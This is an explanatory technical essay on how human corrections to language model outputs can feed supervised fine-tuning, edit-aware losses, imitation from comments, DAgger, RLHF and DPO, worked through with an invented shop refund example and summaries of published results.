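# Direct and indirect methods for turning human corrections into language model improvements

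## What a human correction contains and where it can be applied

Many organizations that use language models have people check the output. A doctor reads a model's draft of a visit note before signing it, and a support agent rewrites a reply before a customer sees it. A human correction is a reviewer's change to one specific output, or a comment on it, which the organization stores with the input that produced the output. Developers can use corrections to improve later outputs in four main ways. They can train the model to produce the corrected text, train it to prefer the corrected text to the original, write a new standing instruction for it, or add a check that stops bad outputs before they reach anyone. All four methods can start from the same correction, but they use different parts of it.

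### How a deployed model produces an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given an input x, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of human feedback in text generation, describe the probability of a whole output y as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it:

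P_θ(y | x) = P_θ(y₁ | x) × P_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × P_θ(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here θ stands for the weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Even a small current model has billions of them. They stay fixed in ordinary use, so a reviewer who rewrites a bad answer does not change the model. The next person who asks the same question gets an answer drawn from the same probabilities. Most systems pick tokens partly at random, so that answer may be right or wrong.

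The input x contains more than the user's question. The company that deploys the model begins every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions such as "You are the assistant of a kitchenware shop". It may also add documents the model needs for its answer, such as the shop's returns policy. Developers call this grounding.

A developer can therefore change θ, change x, or leave both alone and act on y once the model has produced it. Microsoft's *Mitigate potential harms* divides the system into four layers: the model, the safety system around it, the system message and grounding, and the user experience. According to Microsoft's *Infuse responsible AI tools and practices in your LLMOps*, the model and the safety system usually belong to the platform and work the same way for many applications, while the other two layers depend on the application's purpose. A shop that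 rents its model from a provider has complete control over its own system prompt but can change the weights only if the provider offers that option.

### The correction record

In an invented example, a customer tells an online shop's customer service assistant that a kettle bought three weeks ago has stopped working, and asks for a refund. The assistant replies, "Refunds are 60 days. Send it back and you'll get your money."

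This reply gives the wrong refund period (the shop allows 30 days). It also promises a refund, which the assistant cannot do because the returns team inspects every item first, and its tone is curt. A reviewer fixes all three faults in one edit: "I'm sorry the kettle has stopped working. You can request a refund within 30 days of purchase, so you are still in time. Once you send it back, our returns team will inspect it and tell you whether we can refund you." The reviewer also leaves a comment: "It's 30 days, and we can't promise refunds."

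The full record of this correction has four parts: the input x, the original output y, the corrected text y′ and the optional comment. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses the first three to describe data from writing and coding assistants. For an email assistant, the paper's x includes the user's request, the existing document and application data such as a calendar. A developer who saves only the customer's last message can't tell later what information the model had. If the reviewer changes nothing, then y′ = y, which the paper calls an empty edit. Empty edits are worth storing because they mark answers that someone found acceptable, although some will only mean that nobody read the answer closely.

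Misra and colleagues point out that developers can read one such record in three ways. The corrected text is an example of what the model should have written. The pair is a preference, since the user evidently liked y′ better than y. The edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn y into y′, is a penalty. This penalty is rough because it measures the reviewer's work rather than how serious the mistake was. In the refund example, changing "60" to "30" takes one substitution and the apology takes a whole new sentence, yet the wrong number is the fault that could cost the shop money.

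A single edit can also mix changes made for different reasons. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied how clinicians edit notes drafted by an AI scribe and split each edit into "atomic edits", the smallest changes that follow from one intent. The refund edit contains three atomic edits. The paper then sorts atomic edits in several ways, two of which matter outside medicine.

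A correction is grounded if the model's input supports it. In a corpus of 30,000 patient encounters, Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one ungrounded edit, such as a detail the clinician knew but the model had never received. Such edits are often accurate, but the model could not have derived them, so training on them risks teaching it to make details up. When a reviewer uses the returns policy to correct an assistant's answer about a refund, the model misread the policy if it was in the input; otherwise, the reviewer supplied a fact the assistant could not have known.

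They also ask whether a change is global, something everyone would want, or personal to the editor. The apology might be the shop's house style or just this reviewer's taste. The same problem occurs in ordinary chat. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a model judged that only 47.9% of complaints and corrections from real users should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is adding a personal requirement, not correcting a fault in the recipe.

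A developer can only partly recover these distinctions from the text alone. Jeong and colleagues built an automatic tagger and compared it with expert judgments on simulated edits to hospital summaries. The tagger agreed with the experts on whether an edit was grounded or ungrounded about 78% of the time, at least for one of the three models that wrote the drafts. It agreed with them on whether an edit was global or personal 52% of the time, in a sample of just 25 edits, and the experts themselves were unanimous on only 64% of those. Asking reviewers why they made a change at the time is much safer than inferring the reason from the text.

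### What edits, ratings, rankings and comments each reveal

Most of the human feedback that developers train on does not come as edits. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes how the formats are related. A rating judges one output by itself, and a comparison is the relative version of a rating. A demonstration is a good output produced from scratch, and a correction is the relative version of a demonstration because it starts from the model's output.

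If the reviewer had only given the refund reply 2 out of 7, the developer would know roughly how bad it was, but not which part was wrong. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in long answers, where a low mark for correctness does not locate the mistake among thousands of words. People also use scales very differently. When experts rated aesthetic quality from 1 to 5 for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), one expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81% among the experts. The experts agreed more when they chose between two items. Each expert's ranking then correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings.

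Rankings are the usual choice for training, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook. Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, but a ranking holds very little information. Some interfaces let people mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers commonly reduce this to a binary signal before training. Lambert also notes that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and may itself be wrong. For example, if a labeler prefers a friendly reply that also gives 60 days to the curt refund reply, the wrong refund period goes into the data as part of the preferred answer.

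There is some evidence that this happens. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested which kinds of error explained people's overall scores. Refusals to answer counted most, and factual errors and inconsistencies much less. Choosing between long answers is also hard, because one seldom beats another in every respect. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) found only moderate agreement between annotators on such choices (a Fleiss kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, argues that pairwise comparison is a very limited way for people to communicate what they want.

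A developer also can't treat ratings and rankings as two versions of the same data. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both for the same pairs of answers and found that they disagreed in 58% of 500 human comparisons. That figure includes pairs where someone gave equal ratings but then picked a winner, and the disagreements clustered on answers that people saw as close in quality. Still, the format affected people's judgments. Annotators tended to rate denser answers higher, but favored accuracy when they compared two answers side by side.

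Written comments can carry much more, depending on how specific they are. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by planting errors in good answers to hard questions, mostly in code and mathematics, and asking a model to revise the answers. A second model judged whether each revision repaired the planted error. With no comment, the small model Qwen3-8B repaired 49% of the errors. The rate rose to 60% when a comment said only that something was wrong, to 66% when it named the problem and to 81% when it gave the fix. The stronger Gemini 3 Flash went from 86% to 90%, 93% and 96% over the same steps. A model wrote the comments, and the test involved no training, so it does not measure how much a model would retain. The results still suggest that even a vague complaint is worth storing, and that a weaker model gains more from being told exactly what to do.

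An edit contains the whole fix but not the reason for it. The developer can derive a ranking (y′ over y) and a crude score (the edit distance) from the edit, but cannot reconstruct the edit from either. In the refund record, the comment "we can't promise refunds" applies to every product, while the edit only shows one reply about one kettle. However, the comment does not cover tone, and the developer would miss that fault without the edit. Comments and edits work best together, provided they match. Wang and colleagues had one group of annotators write comments and another group edit the answers accordingly, but early on the editors often ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. The team had not recorded which comments each editor used, so it later had to infer this from the editors' change summaries.

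CH-Wang and colleagues describe direct editing as mentally demanding and hard to scale, and propose that annotators mark the passages they like or dislike and give reasons. Doing this on top of choosing between two answers took 455 seconds per pair, against 419 for the choice alone. The extra time seems worthwhile for paid annotators. But the effort of editing matters less for a clinician or support agent who has to fix the text before sending it anyway.

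### Direct and indirect methods

A direct method trains the model to produce the corrected text. The standard technique is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training that raises the probability of given target texts. An indirect method first turns the correction into a preference, an instruction or a check, which then changes the system's behaviour.

Fernandes and colleagues use "direct" differently. They distinguish methods that use the human feedback itself, which they call direct, from methods that first train a model to imitate it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in its usual form belongs to the second group, because developers train a reward model to score outputs as people would and then train the language model to earn high scores. The direct group includes training on answers that people approved. It also includes feedback memory, where the system keeps old comments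 and retrieves the relevant ones for new inputs, which need not change the weights. Feedback memory is indirect if methods are classified by what happens to the corrected text, because the comment works as an instruction.

The word "direct" also appears in direct preference optimization (DPO), where it means that the language model is trained on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, and a correction supplies such a pair. The corrected text enters the training, as in SFT, but only as the better half of a comparison. DPO trains the model to widen the gap in log-probability between the corrected reply y′ and the original reply y, relative to the starting model, and it can do that by making y less likely without making y′ more likely. DPO is a borderline case, but it counts as indirect because the correction is first turned into a preference.

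For the refund edit, the four methods would store the following.

| Method | What it stores from the refund edit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the corrected text (SFT) | The customer's message and its context, with the reviewer's full reply as the target | The original reply and the comment |
| Learning a preference (RLHF or DPO) | The same input with both replies, the reviewer's marked as better | Which of the three changes made it better |
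| Changing the system prompt | "The refund period is 30 days. Never promise a refund; the returns team decides. Acknowledge the customer's problem first." | The reviewer's wording and the particular case |
| Checking outputs outside the model (a guardrail) | A rule that blocks or escalates any reply that gives another refund period or promises a refund | The better reply, and probably the tone, which is hard to put into a rule |

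With the two training methods, the developer stores the case, and training determines how broadly the fix applies. For an instruction or a guardrail, someone has to decide the scope in advance. For example, they have to decide whether the 30-day limit also applies to sale items, and whether the rule against promising refunds should block a message to a customer whose refund the returns team has already approved.

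## The case for training on the corrected text

Training on the corrected text is the simplest of the four methods. The developer only has to pair the customer's message with the reviewer's reply about the kettle and run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the pair.

The main argument for this method is that an edit shows the wanted behaviour in full. The refund reply contains the right number of days, an apology, the steps in the right order and a polite way to say that someone else decides. Nobody has to write a rule for any of this. Misra and colleagues point out that users of real applications are not prompt engineers and may not be aware of all their preferences. These users can still fix a draft until they are happy with it.

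A corrected text can also show the model something it never produces by itself, which a ranking of its own answers can't do. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) compared the two methods on 21 image-description prompts. When annotators ranked four of the model's answers, the best was good enough to train on for only 11 prompts. When they edited a single answer, they got a usable one for all 21, because they kept editing until it was good enough.

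SFT needs no intermediate model either. It trains the language model on the reviewer's own text, so the model can't pick up a reward model's mistakes. The fix is stored in the weights, so the developer doesn't have to add a sentence to the system prompt for every fault and pay to process it on every request.

### How much of the training signal comes from the edit

SFT adjusts the weights θ to lower this loss:

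L(θ) = −log P_θ(y′ | x) = −[log P_θ(y′₁ | x) + log P_θ(y′₂ | x, y′₁) + log P_θ(y′₃ | x, y′₁, y′₂) + …]

Each token of the corrected text y′ adds to the loss, and it adds more if the model gave that token a low probability. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 and a token with probability 0.05 adds about 3.0. The formula is the same for tokens that the reviewer wrote and tokens that the reviewer left alone.

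This matters when the edit is small and the answer is long. Suppose the reviewer changed four tokens, and the model assigns a probability of 0.05 to each new token and 0.9 to every other token.

| Length of the corrected answer | Loss from the 4 changed tokens | Loss from all other tokens | Changed tokens' share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 12.0 | 3.8 | 76% |
| 400 tokens | 12.0 | 41.7 | 22% |

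Most of the loss comes from the correction in the short answer, but from text the model would have written anyway in the long one. The edit influences training even less than its share of the loss suggests. Training raises the model's internal score for each target token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. Since 1 − p is 0.95 for a changed token and 0.1 for an unchanged one, the four changed tokens account for about 51% of the total increase in the short answer and only 9% in the long one.

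This problem is worse when reviewers change less of the text. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) describes a set of clinical notes collected from doctors and scribes, in which 6.17% of the tokens differed from the model's draft on average. With the probabilities above, those changed tokens would account for about 65% of the loss. The problem mostly arises when a reviewer fixes one number or name in a page of otherwise good text, and those fixes are often the most important.

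### Weighting and contrasting the edited words

One remedy is to multiply the loss on the changed tokens. A weight of 10 would raise their share of the loss in the 400-token answer from 22% to 74%. But this still doesn't use the words the reviewer deleted, which are the clearest evidence of what the model got wrong.

Yao and colleagues use both texts in a method they call SALT, for sequence alignment (un)likelihood training. A standard alignment algorithm lines up the model's draft with the edited version and sorts the tokens into those the reviewer kept, added and deleted. For kept and added tokens, SALT uses the ordinary loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token. For deleted tokens it uses −log(1 − p), which is high when p is high. The loss on a deleted token falls from 2.3 to 0.1 as training lowers p from 0.9 to 0.1.

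In the paper's example, the draft is "patient takes one aspirin daily" and the edited version is "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". SALT makes "takes", "one" and "daily" less likely, makes "doesn't want to take" more likely, and reinforces "patient" and "aspirin".

Yao and colleagues tested SALT on a model that already summarized conversations between doctors and patients. They trained it further on 1,279 short passages from notes that seven physicians had used, each with the model's summary and the edited one. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the edited summary, was 57.8 after ordinary SFT and 58.4 after SALT. Overlap in medical concepts was 61.0 after SFT and 62.1 after SALT. Giving the added words more weight, without using the deleted ones, hardly changed either score, so most of the gain seems to come from the contrast between the two summaries.

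These improvements are small, and they came with a drawback. The SALT model repeated about 5% fewer of the deleted words than the SFT model, but it also produced 7% fewer of the words the reviewers had added (though 7% more of the added medical concepts). SALT also treats deleted words as errors. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a user was fixing an error or following a personal preference. If it was a preference, SALT teaches the model to avoid a good word.

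### What translation systems learned from post-edits

Machine translation systems learned from corrections well before today's chatbots did. The system drafts a translation and a person corrects it, a process translators call post-editing. The standard approach uses the SFT loss above to train on the corrected sentence as if a translator had written it from scratch.

Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, asked whether a full correction is necessary. Ten students, most of them in translation or interpreting, worked on English-to-German translations of TED talks, rewriting some sentences and only marking the wrong words in others. Because the marks gave the system no new text to imitate, training instead made it less likely to produce the marked words and more likely to produce the unmarked ones.

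Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. Training on roughly a thousand sentences of either kind raised the system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 23.9 to 24.6. Training on a fifth of the corrections, which took about as much effort as all of the markings, raised it to 24.1. Human raters saw a slight advantage for corrections. After training on corrections, they preferred the new system in 49% of cases and the old one in 35%. After training on markings, they preferred the new system in 43% and the old one in 36%.

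An organization that pays annotators by the hour would therefore have done better with markings in this study. The result is less relevant to a support agent who has to fix the reply anyway, because the correction then takes no extra time. Markings also can't show a missing word or wrong word order. The students agreed more on how much of a sentence was wrong when they corrected it (0.54) than when they marked it (0.20), where 1 is perfect agreement.

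However, people who can rewrite a text tend to change too much of it. The students left 273 sentences untouched when marking errors but only 3 when correcting them, out of just over a thousand in each case. Kreutzer and colleagues found that the students had changed translations that were already accurate and fluent. SFT treats these changes the same as real fixes, and SALT would also push the model away from the original wording.

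### Turning comments into corrected text

Sometimes the reviewer leaves a comment but no edit. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, describe a way to train on these too, which they call imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). It has three steps:

1. A language model receives the input, the original answer and the comment, and writes several revised answers.
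2. A language model judges which revision follows the comment best.
3. The developer trains the model to produce that revision from the input alone, with the usual SFT loss.

In the refund case, a model would be given the curt reply and the comment "It's 30 days, and we can't promise refunds," and would revise the reply. The revision would take the place of the reviewer's rewrite in the training data. The training example leaves out the comment and the old reply, since the model won't have them when the next customer writes.

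Scheurer and colleagues tried this on summaries of Reddit posts. For each of 5,000 summaries, annotators commented on the most important shortcoming and wrote an ideal summary, so the researchers could compare the two kinds of target. Human judges preferred the ILF model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, against 28.9% for a model trained on the human-written summaries and 22.5% for the model that wrote the first drafts. The gap between the first two is about the size of the statistical error, so it is safe to conclude only that a short comment did about as well as a full rewrite. When the researchers drew 64 summaries from the ILF model and used a reward model to pick the best, the figure rose to 50.8%.

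This result is surprising because the revisions were worse than the human summaries. They addressed the comment's main point only 57% of the time, compared with 74% for the human summaries, even though the human writers had not set out to follow the comment. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that model-written revisions are easier for a model to learn, and the trained model did predict them better. But training on them moved the model further from its starting point than training on human summaries did, the opposite of what the researchers had expected, so the explanation remains open.

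ILF depends on a model that can follow a comment, which in 2023 ruled out small models. When asked to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model got the result exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the next largest 8.2%. This is less of a limit now. In the planted-error test by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, even a small model made most of the repairs when the comment included the fix.

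Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA collected comments and edits on a larger scale for HelpSteer3, with more than 7,000 annotators. Three to five annotators commented on each answer, and the editors saw only the comments from the three who agreed most about how helpful it was. The team left out answers that most annotators had rated perfect, which no edit could improve, and answers rated not helpful, which would have needed a complete rewrite. The dataset they used to train an editing model has 14,461 answers.

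NVIDIA trained one model to write comments on an answer and another to edit the answer in line with them, instead of training a chatbot directly on these edits. When a user sends a request, a chatbot drafts an answer, the comment model comments on it and the edit model revises it. This raised the score of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from 62.4 to 74.8 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

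The edit model gives a practical example of the dilution in the 400-token answer. After SFT on the human edits, it returned about 30% of answers completely unchanged, even when the comments described clear problems. Wang and colleagues believe it had learned to copy the draft because human editors keep most of the tokens, so copying already gives a low loss on most of them. An ordinary chatbot can't do this because it isn't given the old answer, but small edits make up just as small a part of its loss. The team needed an indirect method to stop the copying. They trained a reward model to score good edits above bad or missing ones, then used reinforcement learning.

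The team also trained chatbots on the finished answers, so that they would write the improved version at the first attempt. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard. Most of that gain probably came from imitating a better model, since the drafts came from NVIDIA's own Nemotron 70B, which scored 85.0 before any editing. Training Nemotron on edited versions of its own drafts is the fairer test, and this raised its score from 85.0 to 88.4. Models wrote all of these edits, and the human corrections were used only to train those models.

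### When the corrected text is still not good enough

Misra and colleagues raise the objection that people may improve a reply only partly, so SFT on user edits may train the model on text that is still far from the best reply. Suppose a busy reviewer changes "60 days" to "30 days" in the refund reply and sends the rest as it was. The model then trains on the right number, but also on the curt tone and the promise of a refund.

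Kreutzer and colleagues saw this in translation. Errors that didn't disturb the flow of a sentence tended to survive correction, especially when the sentence also had a more obvious error. In one case the system had changed the software name "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the wrong name stayed in the corrected text. They compare this to the game of telephone.

SFT on the corrected text is useful as long as that text is better than what the model writes now. Any fault the reviewer missed was already in the model's draft, so training on it mostly preserves an existing fault and seldom creates a new one. The next reviewer may catch it. The developer can also leave out some corrections, as NVIDIA did with answers that needed a complete rewrite, or give the unchanged tokens a weight of zero, so that training on the hasty refund edit teaches "30" without reinforcing the promise.

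This reply works for faults that reviewers occasionally miss, but not for faults they never notice or for good-looking edits that contain facts the model couldn't have known. Preference learning needs only the weaker assumption that y′ is better than y, which is the main reason to consider it when edits are hasty.

### When the model would not have written the corrected text itself

The other objection is that training differs from use. During SFT, the model predicts each token of the corrected text from the reviewer's earlier tokens, which are all assumed to be right, but in use it continues from its own earlier tokens, some of which are wrong. According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026), small errors therefore accumulate as the text gets longer, and the model never learns to recover from them because its training examples don't contain any.

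Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how bad this can get. Suppose a learner imitating an expert errs with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations the expert would have been in. If errors had no further effect, it would make about Tε mistakes in T steps. But a mistake at any step can lead to a situation the expert never demonstrated, where every later step may go wrong too. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with T²ε. For a 50-step task with a 1% error rate, the learner would make an average of 0.5 mistakes if errors had no further effect, and up to 25 if they did.

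The paper's clearest example is a racing game whose track floats in space. A program learned to steer from a human player's laps and kept falling off. Training on more of the human's laps didn't help, because the human always drove well and so never showed how to get back from the edge.

Their solution is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. Then the learner drives, and the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached. These answers are added to the dataset, the learner retrains on all of it, and the process repeats. After 15 rounds the program no longer fell off the track. Ross and colleagues also prove that with DAgger the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to T, if the expert could recover quickly from any single error.

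Collecting corrections from a deployed system already does part of what DAgger does, since reviewers respond to what the model actually did. The benefit is greatest in conversations with several turns. Suppose the assistant has told the customer "60 days", and the reviewer corrects only its next message to read, "I'm sorry, I gave you the wrong period earlier. It is 30 days." The mistake is now part of the input x, and the corrected text shows how to recover from it. If a developer fixes the mistake in the earlier turn before training, the model loses this example of recovery. Developers also have to keep collecting corrections after each round of training, because the new model will make different mistakes.

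Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, tested the idea on language models that fix software bugs over many turns. A stronger model acted as the expert for the model being trained, the student. The expert took some turns itself, fewer as training went on, and supplied the right action for every turn, including the student's. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, a student with 8 billion weights solved 29.8% after this training, compared with 23.4% after ordinary SFT on the expert's successful runs. A student with 4 billion weights solved 27.3% and 22.9%, respectively.

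These models are small and well behind current ones, but the comparison is still good evidence that errors compound in long tasks. Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's choices were from the expert's in situations that the student's own actions had led to. With SFT the gap shrank at first and then widened as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed small. Using DAgger with human corrections would be too expensive, because a reviewer would have to give the right action at every turn of every task.

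The problem is probably much smaller for a single short reply. When Ross and colleagues applied DAgger to reading handwritten words, where each guess depended on only one earlier guess, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

Reviewers can also keep the corrected text within a single reply closer to what the model would write. In onPanda, the reviewer finds the first wrong token, replaces it, and lets the model rewrite the rest, repeating until the answer is good. In the refund reply, the reviewer would change "60" to "30" and the model would continue from the right number. If the model promised a refund again, the reviewer would stop it at that word.

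Yang and colleagues measured the difference with perplexity, the exponential of the average SFT loss per token, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model. Perplexity was 1.17 for the model's own answers, 1.18 for answers that annotators had corrected in this way, and 1.60 for answers they had edited by hand. The average loss per token was about three times as high for the hand-edited answers as for the model's own. Some of that extra loss comes from the correction itself, which the model needs to learn, but much of it may come from the editor's phrasing. The new procedure also cut the median time per answer from 681 to 330 seconds.

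That comparison involved only three annotators. The approach also suits answers with few errors, since annotators must constantly interrupt a model that makes a mistake in every sentence. Yang and colleagues have not yet trained a model on the resulting data, so it is still unknown whether text closer to the model's own makes better training data.

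## The case for learning what reviewers prefer

Preference learning can use hasty edits that would make poor SFT targets, because the corrected text only has to be better than the original. It also suits reviewers who can judge an explanation of the returns policy but would struggle to write one.

A learned preference can also be applied to inputs that no reviewer has looked at. SFT on 500 corrections covers only 500 inputs, while a reward model trained on the same corrections can score new answers to any number of inputs. The language model writes those answers itself, mistakes included, so it trains on the kind of text it will produce in use. This addresses the same mismatch as DAgger, without requiring a reviewer to supply the right words each time.

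### How RLHF learns from a pair

RLHF usually starts from a model that has already been through SFT, so developers tend to add RLHF to the direct method instead of choosing between the two. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which the model writes two answers to the same input and a labeler picks the better one. An organization that stores corrections already has such pairs, with the corrected reply y′ as the preferred answer and the original reply y as the rejected one.

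The developer then needs a way to get from choices to scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(y′ preferred to y) = exp(r(x, y′)) / [exp(r(x, y′)) + exp(r(x, y))] = σ(r(x, y′) − r(x, y))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The formula is limited because it assumes one score for everyone. If half of the reviewers like the apology in the refund reply and the other half find it insincere, the gap is zero, just as it would be if nobody cared.

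The reward model learns to estimate these scores. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. Training lowers this loss:

L = −log σ(r(x, y′) − r(x, y))

Suppose the reward model first scores the curt refund reply 1.0 and the corrected one 0.2. The gap is −0.8 and the loss is 1.17. If training reverses the gap to +0.8, the loss falls to 0.37. One pair doesn't show which of the three changes mattered, so the reward model needs many pairs with different changes.

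In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm in early RLHF was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the model can change in one update. The goal is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(P_θ ‖ P_ref)

where E is the average over the model's own answers and P_ref is the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. It is the average of log[P_θ(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)] over the trained model's answers, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The developer sets β to decide how much that distance costs. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 points of reward.

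The penalty matters because the reward model learned from the starting model's answers, and its scores become less reliable for answers unlike those. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty also keeps the language model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

### From InstructGPT to current practice

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early test of this procedure, InstructGPT, a model built from OpenAI's GPT-3. The SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts with human-written answers. For another 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Ranking is an efficient way to collect pairs, since four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels.

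Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the largest SFT model (175 billion weights) 73.4% of the time. This is good evidence that rankings add a lot to SFT, but it doesn't show that they are better than corrected text. InstructGPT was trained on the SFT data as well as the rankings, and the SFT answers were written from scratch, so the study didn't test corrections.

Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether a reward model can substitute for human labelers. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the unseen group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. Two labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted an unseen labeler's choice nearly as well as another labeler would have.

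Developers have since changed both when they collect judgments and where they get them. They now try to collect preferences on-policy, which means on answers from the current model or a closely related one. Lambert explains that models write differently, so judgments about another model's answers are less useful. This makes human preferences expensive, because the data goes out of date as the model changes. Lambert puts a small contract at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and expects the developer to discard more of the early batches. Many teams therefore use judgments from AI models. The balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models isn't public.

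By 2026, as *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes, replacing the single reward score with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a prompt, had also become standard. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The training algorithm compares each answer with others to the same prompt, so the rewards only need to show which answers did better than average.

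Rubrics suit corrections well, especially corrections with comments. The shop could give a weight of 3 to stating the 30-day period, 3 to not promising a refund and 1 to acknowledging the problem. A reply that acknowledges the problem and states the 30-day period but promises a refund would score 4 out of 7. This score gives the model much more information than "worse than the other reply", although someone has to write the criteria and choose the weights.

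### Training on pairs without a reward model

DPO removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the penalized objective above. For a single input x, that objective is the average, over the model's answers, of

r(x, y) − β log[P_θ(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)]

The derivation begins by defining a model P* that raises the probability of high-scoring answers and lowers that of low-scoring ones:

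P*(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log[P*(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

If we put this expression for r into the objective, P_ref cancels and the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β × KL(P_θ ‖ P*)

Training can't change Z(x), and KL is never negative, so the best possible result is KL = 0, which happens when the trained model equals P*. So P* is the model that perfect reinforcement learning would produce.

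Nobody can calculate P* in practice, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula only uses the gap between two scores for the same input, and the term with Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the preference that contains only the language model and its starting point:

P(y′ preferred to y) = σ(β log[P_θ(y′ | x) / P_ref(y′ | x)] − β log[P_θ(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)])

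The DPO loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. The developer can calculate it from the probabilities that the current model and the starting model each assign to the two replies. DPO needs much less computation because the developer doesn't have to generate new answers during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion weights, Rafailov and colleagues found that it did at least as well as RLHF with PPO.

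Suppose β = 0.1 and, after some training, the corrected reply in the refund pair has a log-ratio of +2, so it is about 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start. The original reply has a log-ratio of −1, so it is 0.37 times as likely. The difference is 3, and multiplying by β gives 0.3. The modelled preference is σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554.

| Stage | Log-ratio of corrected reply | Log-ratio of original reply | Modelled preference | Loss |
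|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Worked example | +2 | −1 | 0.574 | 0.554 |
| Both replies less likely | −1 | −4 | 0.574 | 0.554 |
| Much larger gap | +12 | −10 | 0.900 | 0.105 |

The preference is only 0.574 after such a large change in the model because β reduces the effect of large changes. The log-ratios must be 22 apart for the preference to reach 0.9. Each pair also has less influence on the weights as the model learns it, because that influence is proportional to the probability the model still assigns to the wrong order. This probability is 0.5 before training and 0.426 in the worked example.

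### How an edited pair differs from two sampled answers

The standard procedure for DPO samples both answers from the starting model. In an edited pair, the model wrote the worse answer and a person wrote all or part of the better one.

The main advantage is that the pair isolates the fault. Two sampled refund replies would differ in nearly every word, and the labeler's choice might reflect length, tone or the refund period. In a hasty edit from "60 days" to "30 days", only the number differs. The words before the change follow the same text in both replies, so their contributions to the DPO loss cancel exactly. The contributions of the words after it cancel approximately. In SFT, by contrast, the unchanged text dilutes a small edit.

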